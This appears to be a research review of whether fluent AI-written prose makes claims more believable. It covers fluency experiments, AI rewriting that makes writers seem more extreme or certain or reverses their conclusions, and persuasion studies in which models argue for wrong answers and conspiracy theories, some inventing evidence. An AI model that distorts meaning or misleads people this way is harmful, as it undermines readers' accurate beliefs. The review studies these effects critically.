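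Hansen and Wänke reported in 2010 that people judged trivia statements truer when they were written in concrete rather than abstract language. Henderson led a replication as a registered report, which means a journal accepted the design before the results were known. Its two experiments found effects of 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations, both smaller than the original and neither clearly different from zero. The original result may have been due to chance, or the effect may be real but too small to matter much for a single sentence.

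A related claim held that hard-to-read text makes people think harder. In 2007, Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave 40 students a short test of trick questions, and those who got it in a faint, hard-to-read font made fewer mistakes. But when Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled 17 studies of this effect in 2015, with more than 7,000 participants, the font made no difference. There is therefore little support now for the idea that smooth machine prose harms readers by making them less careful, or that publishers could protect them with hard-to-read fonts.

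Repetition reliably raises belief, and legibility may raise it slightly. The evidence is thin for the effect of wording, which matters most to the worry about machine prose. It consists of one result about rhymes, one about long words that concerns the author rather than the truth of the claim, and one about concrete language that did not hold up.

### Ease compared with what?

Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, argue that people respond less to how easy something is to process than to whether it is easier than expected. In an experiment by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008), participants read a series of statements printed at one level of contrast, then a statement at the same or a different level. Clear print made the final statement seem truer, and unclear print made it seem less true, only when the preceding statements were printed at the other level. Similarly,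 in another of the group's studies, participants gave repeated statements higher truth ratings when these were mixed with new ones, but not when all the statements were repeated.

In one of Wänke and Hansen's experiments, people listed either two or eight arguments about letting citizens vote over the internet. Those who listed two said the task was equally easy whether or not earlier tasks had led them to expect an easy one, but the ease affected their opinion of internet voting only when it was unexpected. People apparently treat ease as uninformative when they expect it. Wänke and Hansen do not think that ease feels stronger by contrast with what people expected.

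Experiments with photographs independently support the link between ease and perceived truth. Newman and colleagues reported in 2015 that trivia claims seemed truer beside a related but uninformative picture, such as a bowl of macadamia nuts next to a claim about which plants macadamias are related to. This happened when each person saw some claims with pictures and some without, but not when each person saw only one kind.

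*Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies based on the 2008 colour experiment. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation had worked, but neither the contrast nor an unexpected change in it affected how true the statements seemed. When Aktepe and Heck combined their data with the published studies, the effect of colour looked less robust than researchers had thought. These results weaken both the case for relative ease and the original finding by Reber and Schwarz, on which much of the fluency account is based. The evidence from repetition is stronger. One reviewer of the 2026 meta-analysis treated it as settled that the effect of repetition is larger when people judge a mixture of repeated and new claims, and criticised the first draft for not separating studies that used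 such a mixture from those that did not.

### From trivia to a long argument

Experimenters choose trivia that give participants almost nothing to judge by except how easy a statement is to process. Calio and colleagues started with 404 statements and kept 80 that people could not identify as true or false, such as "The actor Keanu Reeves was born in Lebanon". They did not expect repetition to make statements seem truer when people already knew them to be true. Vogel and colleagues suggest that people rely on a weak cue when they lack a better one. A 3,000-word article on AI timelines offers plenty of better cues, including reasons, named sources and claims that a reader can compare with what she knows, so ease should influence its readers less than it influences participants in the laboratory.

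That holds only for readers who can use the better cues. A reader who doesn't know whether a trend in computing power is evidence about AGI is in much the same position as a student guessing where Osorno is. How she reads also matters. Arguing with the article as she goes resembles the accuracy task that removed the truth effect for Bell and colleagues, while skimming it is closer to what participants did when they rated statements for interest and later believed them more.

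Length could strengthen or weaken the effect of fluency on perceived truth. A long article can repeat its thesis in the title, the introduction, every other section and the conclusion, making it familiar by the end. But readers get used to an author's style within a page or so. If only unexpected ease counts, smooth prose might make the article more believable in the opening paragraph but not in the twentieth, and one garbled sentence near the end might hurt its credibility more than it would in a text that was clumsy throughout.

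The same reasoning applies to everything a person reads. If nearly all text becomes smooth, readers will expect smoothness, and on Wänke and Hansen's account it will stop adding to belief. This would happen even if nobody learned that polish no longer goes with sound argument. The reader in the earlier worked example, who might have needed more than six years of feedback to give up her habit, would lose it because no text stood out. Polish would help an argument most during the transition, while smooth and clumsy arguments still appear side by side.

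Clumsy writers would not benefit from this adjustment. When most prose is fluent, their texts stand out, so a researcher who writes awkwardly and without help could lose credibility for reasons unrelated to her evidence. New ideas may face a similar penalty. If readers have seen most claims about AI many times, familiarity gives none of those claims an advantage over the others, but an unfamiliar claim looks less true beside them.

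This effect depends on how much of a reader's past reading shapes her expectation of how easy a text will be. In the experiments, a few minutes of earlier statements were enough to set it. If only such recent reading matters, a polished article could sway a person every time she turns to it from her colleagues' messages, even after years of reading machine prose. An experiment on machine-written text can therefore get different results depending on whether each participant reads one version or several. Participants who read only one may show no effect of style, although they would prefer the smooth version if they saw both.

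## The same opinion in human and machine wording

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far between people's own writing and a language model's version of the same opinions. Its 1,501 writers resembled the British adult population in age, gender and race. Each considered three political proposals from a pool of 100, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote its own paragraph from either the rating, the bullet points or the full paragraph. The writer edited this version until it reflected their opinion, then chose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain their view to someone.

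Writers changed the machine's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their changes were small. They preferred it to the paragraph they had already written in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

Another 10,017 people, who did not know that AI was involved, each rated ten paragraphs on 29 qualities of the text or its author. The main analysis leaves out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own version, since they would probably not have used the machine's. Compared with the writers' own versions, the machine paragraphs made the writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme on a scale from 0 to 100. Readers found the machine paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. They also thought the writers were more optimistic, better educated and richer. All three models shifted the ratings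 by nearly the same amount on average.

The rise in confidence is about a third of the standard deviation of the ratings, so many human paragraphs still sounded more confident than many machine ones. Most readers saw both kinds, and the experiments with mixed print suggest that such a contrast can exaggerate the effect of fluency. But the ratings shifted in the same direction when Röttger and colleagues counted only the first paragraph each reader rated.

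The writers had also answered some of the same questions about themselves. Readers' impressions matched these answers less well when AI had helped, so the AI was not simply putting into words strong views that the writers had failed to express. The writers' answers provide a neutral standard that a simple comparison of two groups lacks. This standard applies only to beliefs about the writer, because a reader can overestimate how sure someone is about compulsory vaccination without changing her own mind about it.

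Writers who sounded least confident in their own paragraphs gained the most perceived confidence from AI. Those at the 10th percentile gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th gained 2.6. Chance would produce some of this pattern, because each paragraph had only about ten raters, and a human paragraph that happened to get harsh raters would make the gain from AI look larger. But the machine paragraphs also varied less in how confident they seemed, with a standard deviation of 20.5 against 24.1 for the human ones. This makes it harder for readers to judge from tone how sure a writer is.

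### What writers accept

Writers did not want all of these changes. Asked how far they would accept AI making their writing seem clearer, they averaged 81 out of 100, but for making their politics seem more extreme they averaged only 35. Perhaps they approved the paragraphs because they did not know what AI does to an opinion. Röttger and colleagues tested this with 669 new writers, most of whom had to acknowledge a warning before editing the machine's paragraph and again before choosing a version. Some of the warnings mentioned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. None of them reliably changed how often writers edited the text or preferred it. (Warnings to readers might work differently.)

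In a third study, with 769 writers, the researchers tried to change the models' output instead. Without intervention, AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance reduced this to 6.2 points, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers then had the model draft several paragraphs and used software trained on the earlier ratings to pick the one that would probably seem about as extreme as the writer's own. This cut the shift to 3.4 points.

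It also reduced the share of cases in which writers preferred the machine's version from 59% to 49%, probably because the selected paragraphs also seemed less clear and less confident. Readers' ratings of how extreme and how confident a writer seemed were closely correlated (0.60), so it is hard to reduce one without the other. Röttger and colleagues point out that companies that want people to use their writing tools have little reason to accept this trade-off.

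### How much of the shift comes from wording

The shifts in the main study depended on how much of the argument the model had to supply. These are the average changes over the 20 qualities that readers rated from 0 to 100, counting rises and falls alike:

| What the model received | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| The writer's agreement rating | 10.5 |
| The writer's bullet points | 10.2 |
| The full paragraph, with a request to "improve" it | 6.0 |
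| The full paragraph, with a request to "rewrite" it | 4.8 |

A model given only someone's agreement score of 82 out of 100 has to make up every reason in the paragraph. The human and machine versions then contain different arguments, so any difference in readers' impressions may have nothing to do with style. A model given bullet points still supplies explanations and examples, which probably account for much of the 23-point rise in how informative the paragraphs seemed.

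The requests to rewrite come closest to a test of wording, and they produced a little under half the shift that a bare rating did. Wording alone may account for even less, because a model can replace one reason with another without making a paragraph longer. Röttger and colleagues use "distortion" for all of these shifts, including those that come from new content.

Paraphrasing a single sentence leaves a model less room to add new material. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. A sixth model judged whether the original or the paraphrase expressed more certainty, without being told which was which. In one example, a radiologist had suggested that lung disease might explain an enlarged space behind a patient's breastbone, and the paraphrase gave the disease as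 the cause.

The models changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific findings they paraphrased, depending on the model. For radiology, the range was 24% to 38%. When asked to paraphrase the findings as *The New York Times* might report them, two models changed the certainty of about 75%. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. For example, if a model changes the certainty of half the findings and raises it twice as often as it lowers it, a third of all its paraphrases are more certain than the originals and a sixth are less certain. Instructions in the prompt reduced the problem but didn't remove it, and repeated paraphrasing made it worse for the medical sentences.

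These figures depend on a subjective judgement. When 129 people compared some of the same pairs, they agreed only weakly, although the judging model matched their average better than a typical person did. Human writers also drop hedges. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 30% of scientific findings were exaggerated as they passed through the media, so a careless press officer may distort a hedged claim as much as a language model does.

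A lost hedge misleads even readers who reason well. In the earlier example of 200 writers on AI timelines, 80 of the 110 unhedged texts (73%) rested on strong grounds. Suppose a model strips the hedges from half of the other 90 texts, regardless of their grounds. There are then 90 unhedged texts with strong grounds and 65 with weak ones, so the share with strong grounds falls to 58%. A reader who still believes 73%, because she assumes each author decided whether to hedge, is 15 points too confident.

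### Essays about self-driving cars

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied how language models change arguments about self-driving cars, an AI technology. They used 86 essays for or against the cars from the *ArgRewrite V.2* collection (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022). University students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as opinion pieces for a local newspaper. Each student then revised the essay after comments from an expert, so the collection also shows how people change their own drafts. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to expanding on the ideas.

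They measured changes in meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. On a two-dimensional plot of these numbers, the students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, into a region with no human-written essays.

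Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as a move towards support for self-driving cars. In one of their examples, a student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars" because the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. Asked to edit for grammar, Claude wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, but that America is still not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The new reason contradicts the conclusion it is supposed to support, and Claude also dropped the "perhaps". Another student favoured the cars on balance but listed four objections to them. GPT-5 mini kept the verdict but replaced the list with an admission that the technology is imperfect and needs regulation. Because that edit removes evidence, it would affect readers through more than its wording.

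The examples are striking, but nobody counted how many essays supported the cars before and after editing. We can't get that number from the embeddings, because they also reflect tone and vocabulary. The models used far fewer pronouns and more adjectives in their general revisions, which could move an essay across the plot without changing its conclusion. So there is some evidence that the edits favoured the technology, but no estimate of how strongly.

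The result for grammar corrections is also weaker than it looks. In the main tests, the models were asked to correct grammar but also received the expert's comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as language. Without the comments, grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved the essays only about a third as far (0.012 and 0.013 on one measure, against 0.033 and 0.042). The paper's "minimal" edits moved them much further, but the prompt for these asked the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length. A writer who wants only grammar corrected probably runs little risk on average, though a single edit that reverses the meaning of a clause can ruin an argument.

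In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a model. About half of the 55 relied on it heavily. Another model classified each essay's position, and the share of neutral essays was 69% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. The heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them. But the 55 chose how much to use the model, so those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

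A drift towards neutrality seems to conflict with the more extreme opinions in the British study. The results may differ because the British writers supplied a position and the models argued for it. Someone who asks a model whether money brings happiness is more likely to get a balanced answer and paste it in. If writing about AI works the same way, model assistance will make authors who already hold a position sound more committed and undecided authors sound more balanced.

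In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) worked partly with the same self-driving-car essays and concluded that rewriting does not change their meaning. They asked several models to improve arguments and compared the results with the originals on 57 measures. The models shortened all but the briefest texts, chose longer words and merged sentences. In an average first draft about self-driving cars, Llama 3.1, the strongest model, merged sentences between five and six times but added or deleted a whole sentence less than once.

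The two papers disagree partly because they measured different things. Huber and Niklaus used semantic measures that cover tone, coherence and how the parts of a text relate to one another. A rewritten essay could score well on all of them and still argue for the opposite conclusion to the original. Huber and Niklaus also read a small sample of the rewrites, which might have revealed frequent reversals but could easily have missed rare ones.

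The most important finding for readers is that a rewrite can improve an argument's prose while leaving its flaws in place. A model rated nearly all sets of rewrites as more persuasive and coherent than the originals, and two human reviewers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the rewrite 79% of the time. But Llama kept one student's claim that GPS could confuse a self-driving car into driving down a flight of stairs, and did not explain it. When an original cited references, Llama sometimes invented more. Readers who still treat good prose as a sign of effort will give such claims more credit than they deserve.

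### Is machine prose easier to read?

Readers usually find machine-written prose easier to read. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, but the original author wrote one and GPT-4o wrote the other. Readers found the human passage easier to read in only about 30% of pairs.

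But the passages had different content, and the collection they came from included speech and internet writing, which can be hard to follow out of context. One machine passage is easy to read largely because it contains so little information. It introduces a mushroom expert who loves mushrooms, their smell and how they appear after rain.

The participants also tended to assume that a human had written the easier passage. Those who received no feedback identified the human text 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, while those who learned the answer after each pair did so 65% of the time. Readers who take smooth prose as a sign of a human author are unlikely to discount its smoothness as the work of a machine.

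*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine texts whose content was more closely matched. GPT-4o wrote new abstracts for 45 published computer science papers, using extracts from each paper. People with a background in the field then edited either a machine abstract or the original for an imaginary conference, with a bonus if reviewers accepted it. Those who did not know the source rated the machine abstracts 73.0 out of 100 for readability and the originals 67.9. They were also 2.3 points more confident, on a scale from 0 to 50, that their edited versions of the machine abstracts would succeed.

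Readability explains some of this extra confidence, but it is hard to say how much. When Hazra and colleagues adjusted for how readable people found each abstract, the difference in confidence fell by nearly half, to 1.25 points. When they also adjusted for gender and education, it was back up to 2.2. The adjustment has another weakness, because someone who likes an abstract for its content may also rate it as more readable.

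The reviewers, mostly graduate students, compared each edited abstract with the published one. They accepted 71% of the edited machine abstracts and 73% of the edited human ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. So whatever made the editors more hopeful did not sway the reviewers. Expertise may also matter, since editors with doctorates changed machine abstracts more than human ones, while less qualified editors did the reverse.

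Readability formulas tend to rank machine prose as harder. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of US federal research funding, scored grant abstracts with a version of the widely used Flesch formula:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835.

Adding ten words to the average sentence raises the score by about 10 points, and lengthening the average word from 1.5 to 1.7 syllables raises it by about 17. Abstracts with more signs of machine writing had higher scores. *Not too long do read* (2025) applied seven formulas to short summaries of scientific papers, and the models' summaries were harder to read than both human summaries and the original abstracts on all seven. The gap may be growing, since *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026) found that students learning English produced more complex essays with newer models than with older ones.

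These formulas miss much of what makes reading easy. If you shuffled the words within every sentence of an abstract, its Flesch score would stay the same. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) used a better guide, a program trained on recordings of people's eye movements to predict how long readers spend on each word. The program was applied to 496 articles and to machine rewrites that were supposed to keep all the information. The rewrites used longer and rarer words, which take more time to read, but those words were easier to predict from their context. The program predicted that readers would spend slightly more time per word on the rewrites but slightly less time per article, because the rewrites were shorter. Nobody has yet checked these predictions by having people read the two sets of articles.

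The readability formulas and the readers may both be right. The formulas rate machine prose as harder to read because of its long words, but they don't measure coherence or familiar word combinations, which also make reading easier. Theories of fluency are about how easy a text feels, so readers' ratings are more relevant evidence, and readers rate machine prose well. But a reader may call a paragraph clear because it looks professional, even if it was no easier to read.

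### Trust and persuasion

No results so far show that machine wording changes what readers believe about the subject. Röttger and colleagues tested for that effect, and for an effect on trust, with 8,798 new readers. In the trust test, 802 of them read paragraphs and decided how much of 20p to give each author. They understood that the gift would triple and that the author could then return some of it. These readers gave an average of 1.56p more to authors who had used AI.

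The other 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading a paragraph about each one. Machine-written paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than human-written ones did.

Röttger and colleagues chose 200 pairs of paragraphs in which AI had changed readers' impressions the most and 200 in which it had changed them the least. Where impressions had changed the most, AI increased trust by 2.49 points and persuasion by 2.87 points. Where they had changed the least, it increased trust by 0.58 points, with no detectable gain in persuasion. The researchers infer that the effects come from the changes in readers' impressions, not from the use of AI itself.

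That inference is reasonable, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of wording. In every pair, the model worked from bullet points and could add its own explanations and examples. The pairs with the largest changes probably also contained the weakest human paragraphs, because AI altered impressions most when the original writing was poor. Readers should find a paragraph with three developed reasons more convincing than one with a single undeveloped reason, even if the prose makes no difference.

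The results suggest a rough upper limit on the effect of wording. Wording and added content together gave the machine paragraphs an advantage of less than three points, even in pairs chosen because the versions seemed so different, so wording alone probably contributed less. This limit applies to one short paragraph on a familiar political issue. Readers may hold weaker views about AI timelines and change them more, and a long article offers more opportunities to persuade them.

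A better test could use the about 1,500 paragraphs that the model produced in the main study after receiving the writer's full text. Researchers could discard those in which the model had added or dropped a reason, then measure how far each remaining version moved new readers. They would need thousands of participants to detect an effect of a point or less, and several hundred paragraphs about AI to find out whether the result holds for that subject.

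## Experiments on persuasion by language models

Talking with a language model for about ten minutes can move people's political opinions by around ten points on a 0-to-100 scale. An effect that large would be alarming if smooth prose caused it, but might be welcome if people were responding to good evidence. Models may also persuade people with claims that only look like evidence, since few people stop a conversation to check them.

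*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it for nine minutes on average with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The 707 issues were politically balanced, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

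In the last of the three experiments, the effect ranged from 8.6 points for a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 to 11.8 points for a version from March 2025. The two versions are probably the same size, so most of the difference presumably comes from changes OpenAI made late in training. By comparison, using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training would add only an estimated 1.6 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points, despite widespread fears of tailored propaganda.

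Some participants read only a 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Conversations with the same models were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, which implies that the messages moved readers by about 7 points. Articles and posts about AI resemble these messages more than they resemble the conversations.

### Counting checkable claims

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. The plainest was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to moral values, or use deep canvassing, a campaigners' technique of drawing out a voter's own experiences. The instruction to present facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction.

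The researchers also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. This count would include "rents rose 8% last year" but not "renters deserve better". Across the eight sets of instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions.

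Because the instructions were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that asking a model for facts makes it more persuasive, but weaker evidence that the facts themselves persuaded people. A model told to supply evidence may also write longer, better organised and more confident replies, and these experiments did not vary the number of claims separately from those qualities.

### More claims, fewer of them accurate

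A claim counts towards information density whether or not it is true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But whatever made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

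The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points. These conversations contained 22 checkable claims on average, of which 30%, or six to seven claims, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained between five and six checkable claims, of which 16%, or about one claim, were inaccurate.

The inaccurate claims may not explain why these conversations were persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that conversations with more inaccurate claims persuaded people more. They also told one model, Llama 3.1, to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. That was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the view that inaccuracy is a by-product.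 A model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes may run out of accurate ones.

### Arguing for the wrong answer

Most political opinions have no agreed correct answer, so a change of opinion can't show whether a model has left someone better or worse informed. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used a quiz instead. Their 888 quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct ones. Most had a partner in a chat window, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned more for being persuasive. On each question, chance decided whether the partner argued for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers without a partner answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. These are the results for the others:

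| Partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid persuaders, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. Its advantage was larger for wrong answers, perhaps because people already got 70% of the questions right, so their scores had more room to fall than to rise. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was more persuasive than the paid persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers.

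Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the last. The decline came mainly from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 72.6% of the time before they had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, and 60.5% of the time afterwards. Human persuaders were no less persuasive after being caught in this way. So people can learn within a few minutes to trust a model less, provided they know enough to recognize a false argument.

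In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aeroplanes to control people's behaviour. A language model then argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

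On average, GPT-4o raised belief in the false theories by 11.9 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against them, a difference that chance could explain. A version without safeguards produced similar results. Very large changes, however, were more common when the model argued against a theory. With the version without safeguards, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from a theory, and 7% moved that far towards one. Participants thought the model gave them more new information when it argued for a theory.

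The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 23% to 6%, and belief in the theories rose by 4.6 points, less than before. Arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. GPT-4o failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often arguing against it after starting to list accurate facts. Even when it did promote the theory, it was only 64% as effective as without the instruction.

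This result is the best support here for the idea that facts favour true conclusions. But under this instruction, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief by 5 points. A model can mislead people by choosing suggestive true statements and leaving out the context, which checking each claim would not catch.

Later models had widely different effects on belief when Costello and colleagues allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them and lowered belief by 14 points. Of the three that complied, Claude made the fewest false claims (41%, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini) and had the largest effect. The models differ in many other ways, but this result would be surprising if false claims were the main source of their persuasiveness.

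After each conversation promoting a theory, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and participants had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. In the experiment with the unguarded model, belief then fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Participants were also reluctant to pass on their new beliefs. Conversations promoting a theory had much less effect on which social media posts they said they would share than conversations debunking one did.

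### Style, tailoring and dialogue

To see whether presentation matters as well as facts, Liu and colleagues compared the chat messages that Claude and the human persuaders wrote in their quiz. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14. By a standard formula, Claude's messages required an eighth-grade reading level, and the humans' a third- or fourth-grade level. Claude's messages, which were more persuasive, were therefore if anything harder to read, although such formulas are poor guides to how easy a text feels.

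Claude used fewer hedges than the human persuaders, but hedging did not predict whether people took a persuader's advice. The use of maximisers (words such as "absolutely" and "completely") did predict this, and statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's lead of roughly 8. However, the use of maximisers was not randomised, and they may occur alongside other features of confident writing. DeepSeek used even more maximisers than Claude but was less persuasive.

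A better test would keep the argument the same and change its presentation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They had GPT-4 try to change the views of 3,681 Americans on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom. Some participants read one general message, and others read a message tailored to their background and beliefs. A third group argued with the model for six turns. The rest had a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model encouraged them to find their own reasons to change their minds.

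Argyle and colleagues had another model summarize the main argument of each text in a sentence. The full texts differed clearly between the groups, but the summaries largely overlapped. Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor dialogue clearly beat the general message, although the experiments could have detected an advantage of about 2 points. The interview, in which the model supplied no new information or arguments, was often the least effective approach, which fits the idea that content is what persuades people.

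This seems to contradict Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that conversation is much more persuasive than a written message. But Argyle and colleagues' participants spent a few minutes at most with the model, while Hackenburg and colleagues' British conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which gave the model time to make many new claims. Dialogue may be more persuasive mostly because it allows more content. Neither experiment compared fluent prose with clumsy prose, because GPT-4 wrote fluently in every group.

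The strongest evidence against the information-density explanation comes from Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In two experiments with 19,145 people, seven models argued about immigration or the American minimum wage. Conversations with the models raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. These figures are changes in the share of people on one side, so they aren't comparable with changes in average ratings. The video lasted a minute at most, while the models typically wrote about 600 words, so we can't infer much from the comparison about why the models did better.

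Chen and colleagues also reused the instruction that had worked best in the British experiments, which was to present facts. On average it did not help. It raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17 to 20 points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20 to 11. The researchers assigned the instruction to conversations at random, so the drop seriously undermines any simple rule that more facts persuade more people. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 had often urged people to do something, such as call their representative, and it may have lost more by dropping these appeals than it gained from extra evidence.

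A model then rated how prominent ten strategies were in each of 4,790 conversations. People changed their minds more in conversations with calls to action and less in those with hedging or direct challenges to their views. The prominence of sources and numbers made no difference. The hedging result could mean that confident wording persuades, but a model may also hedge more when a person resists, and suggest calling a representative only after the person has been persuaded. The ratings also differ from a count of claims, since a conversation can contain 30 checkable claims and cite few sources.

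### The favourable reading

Language models can change political opinions, which many people find worrying but Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, considers good news. In the British experiments, evidence worked better than psychological techniques such as moral appeals, and tailoring added little. Stafford writes that there are no "Words of Power" that open a citizen's mind, and that models persuade people as anyone else does, by citing evidence and making arguments. On this reading, most of their influence is rational persuasion.

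Stafford also relies on *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), in which models argued for leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that likely Trump voters in the study moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes with a model that favoured her. The models mostly relied on politeness and evidence. Stafford concedes that this is less surprising than it sounds, because they were instructed to argue respectfully and use evidence.

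The favourable reading can be right even if some claims are false. Persuaders on both sides can use the same models, and Stafford expects the side with the better case to have the advantage in the long run. The conspiracy experiments give this some support, since GPT-4o argued much less effectively for false theories once it had to be truthful. A second prediction is that people will stop trusting models that keep misleading them. The quiz supports this, because people listened to Claude less after they caught it arguing for a wrong answer.

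A persuader presents only one side. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the British and election experiments, Argyle writes that good democratic persuasion requires that people can consider reliable information about many positions. A participant who hears 25 claims for a policy and none against it may end up better informed but overconfident. Accuracy can also differ between the sides. In a comment quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models may spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when instructed to be truthful.

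### Comparing models with organised deliberation

Researchers need a standard of good influence to judge whether a change of opinion is an improvement. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes one that does not depend on anyone's view of which opinions are correct. It compares the effect of talking to a model with that of a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens give their opinions on policy proposals before and after they read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. The change in their opinions is an estimate of how the public's views would shift if people had time to look into the matter.

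Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Thirty-four concerned the design of AI chatbots, including how human they should seem, and the rest covered voting, energy, taxes and benefits. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each one of six models. Three quarters of the participants discussed some of the proposals with their model, and the rest talked to theirs about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone.

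Proposals that had gained support through deliberation also tended to gain support after conversations with the models. This was true of both the chatbot proposals and the others, and neither result is likely to be due to chance. The people who talked about travel showed no such pattern, so merely using a chatbot did not produce it.

Deliberation also brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer on a scale from 0 to 10, while conversations with the models left the gap about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may agree too readily with whoever is talking to them, but did not test this explanation.

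The result is encouraging, but it reflects the direction of change more than its size. The correlation would be just as strong if the models had moved every opinion twice as far as deliberation did, so the benchmark can't show that models keep people's beliefs within what the evidence warrants. The results of deliberative polls may also depend on who chooses the briefing materials, and a 2023 poll about chatbots may already be out of date.

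Participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities, including how enjoyable and compelling its replies were, but it changed opinions about as much as the other models did. If most of the persuasion came from a pleasing style, the models that people liked better should have had larger effects.

### Debaters against a slowed-down model

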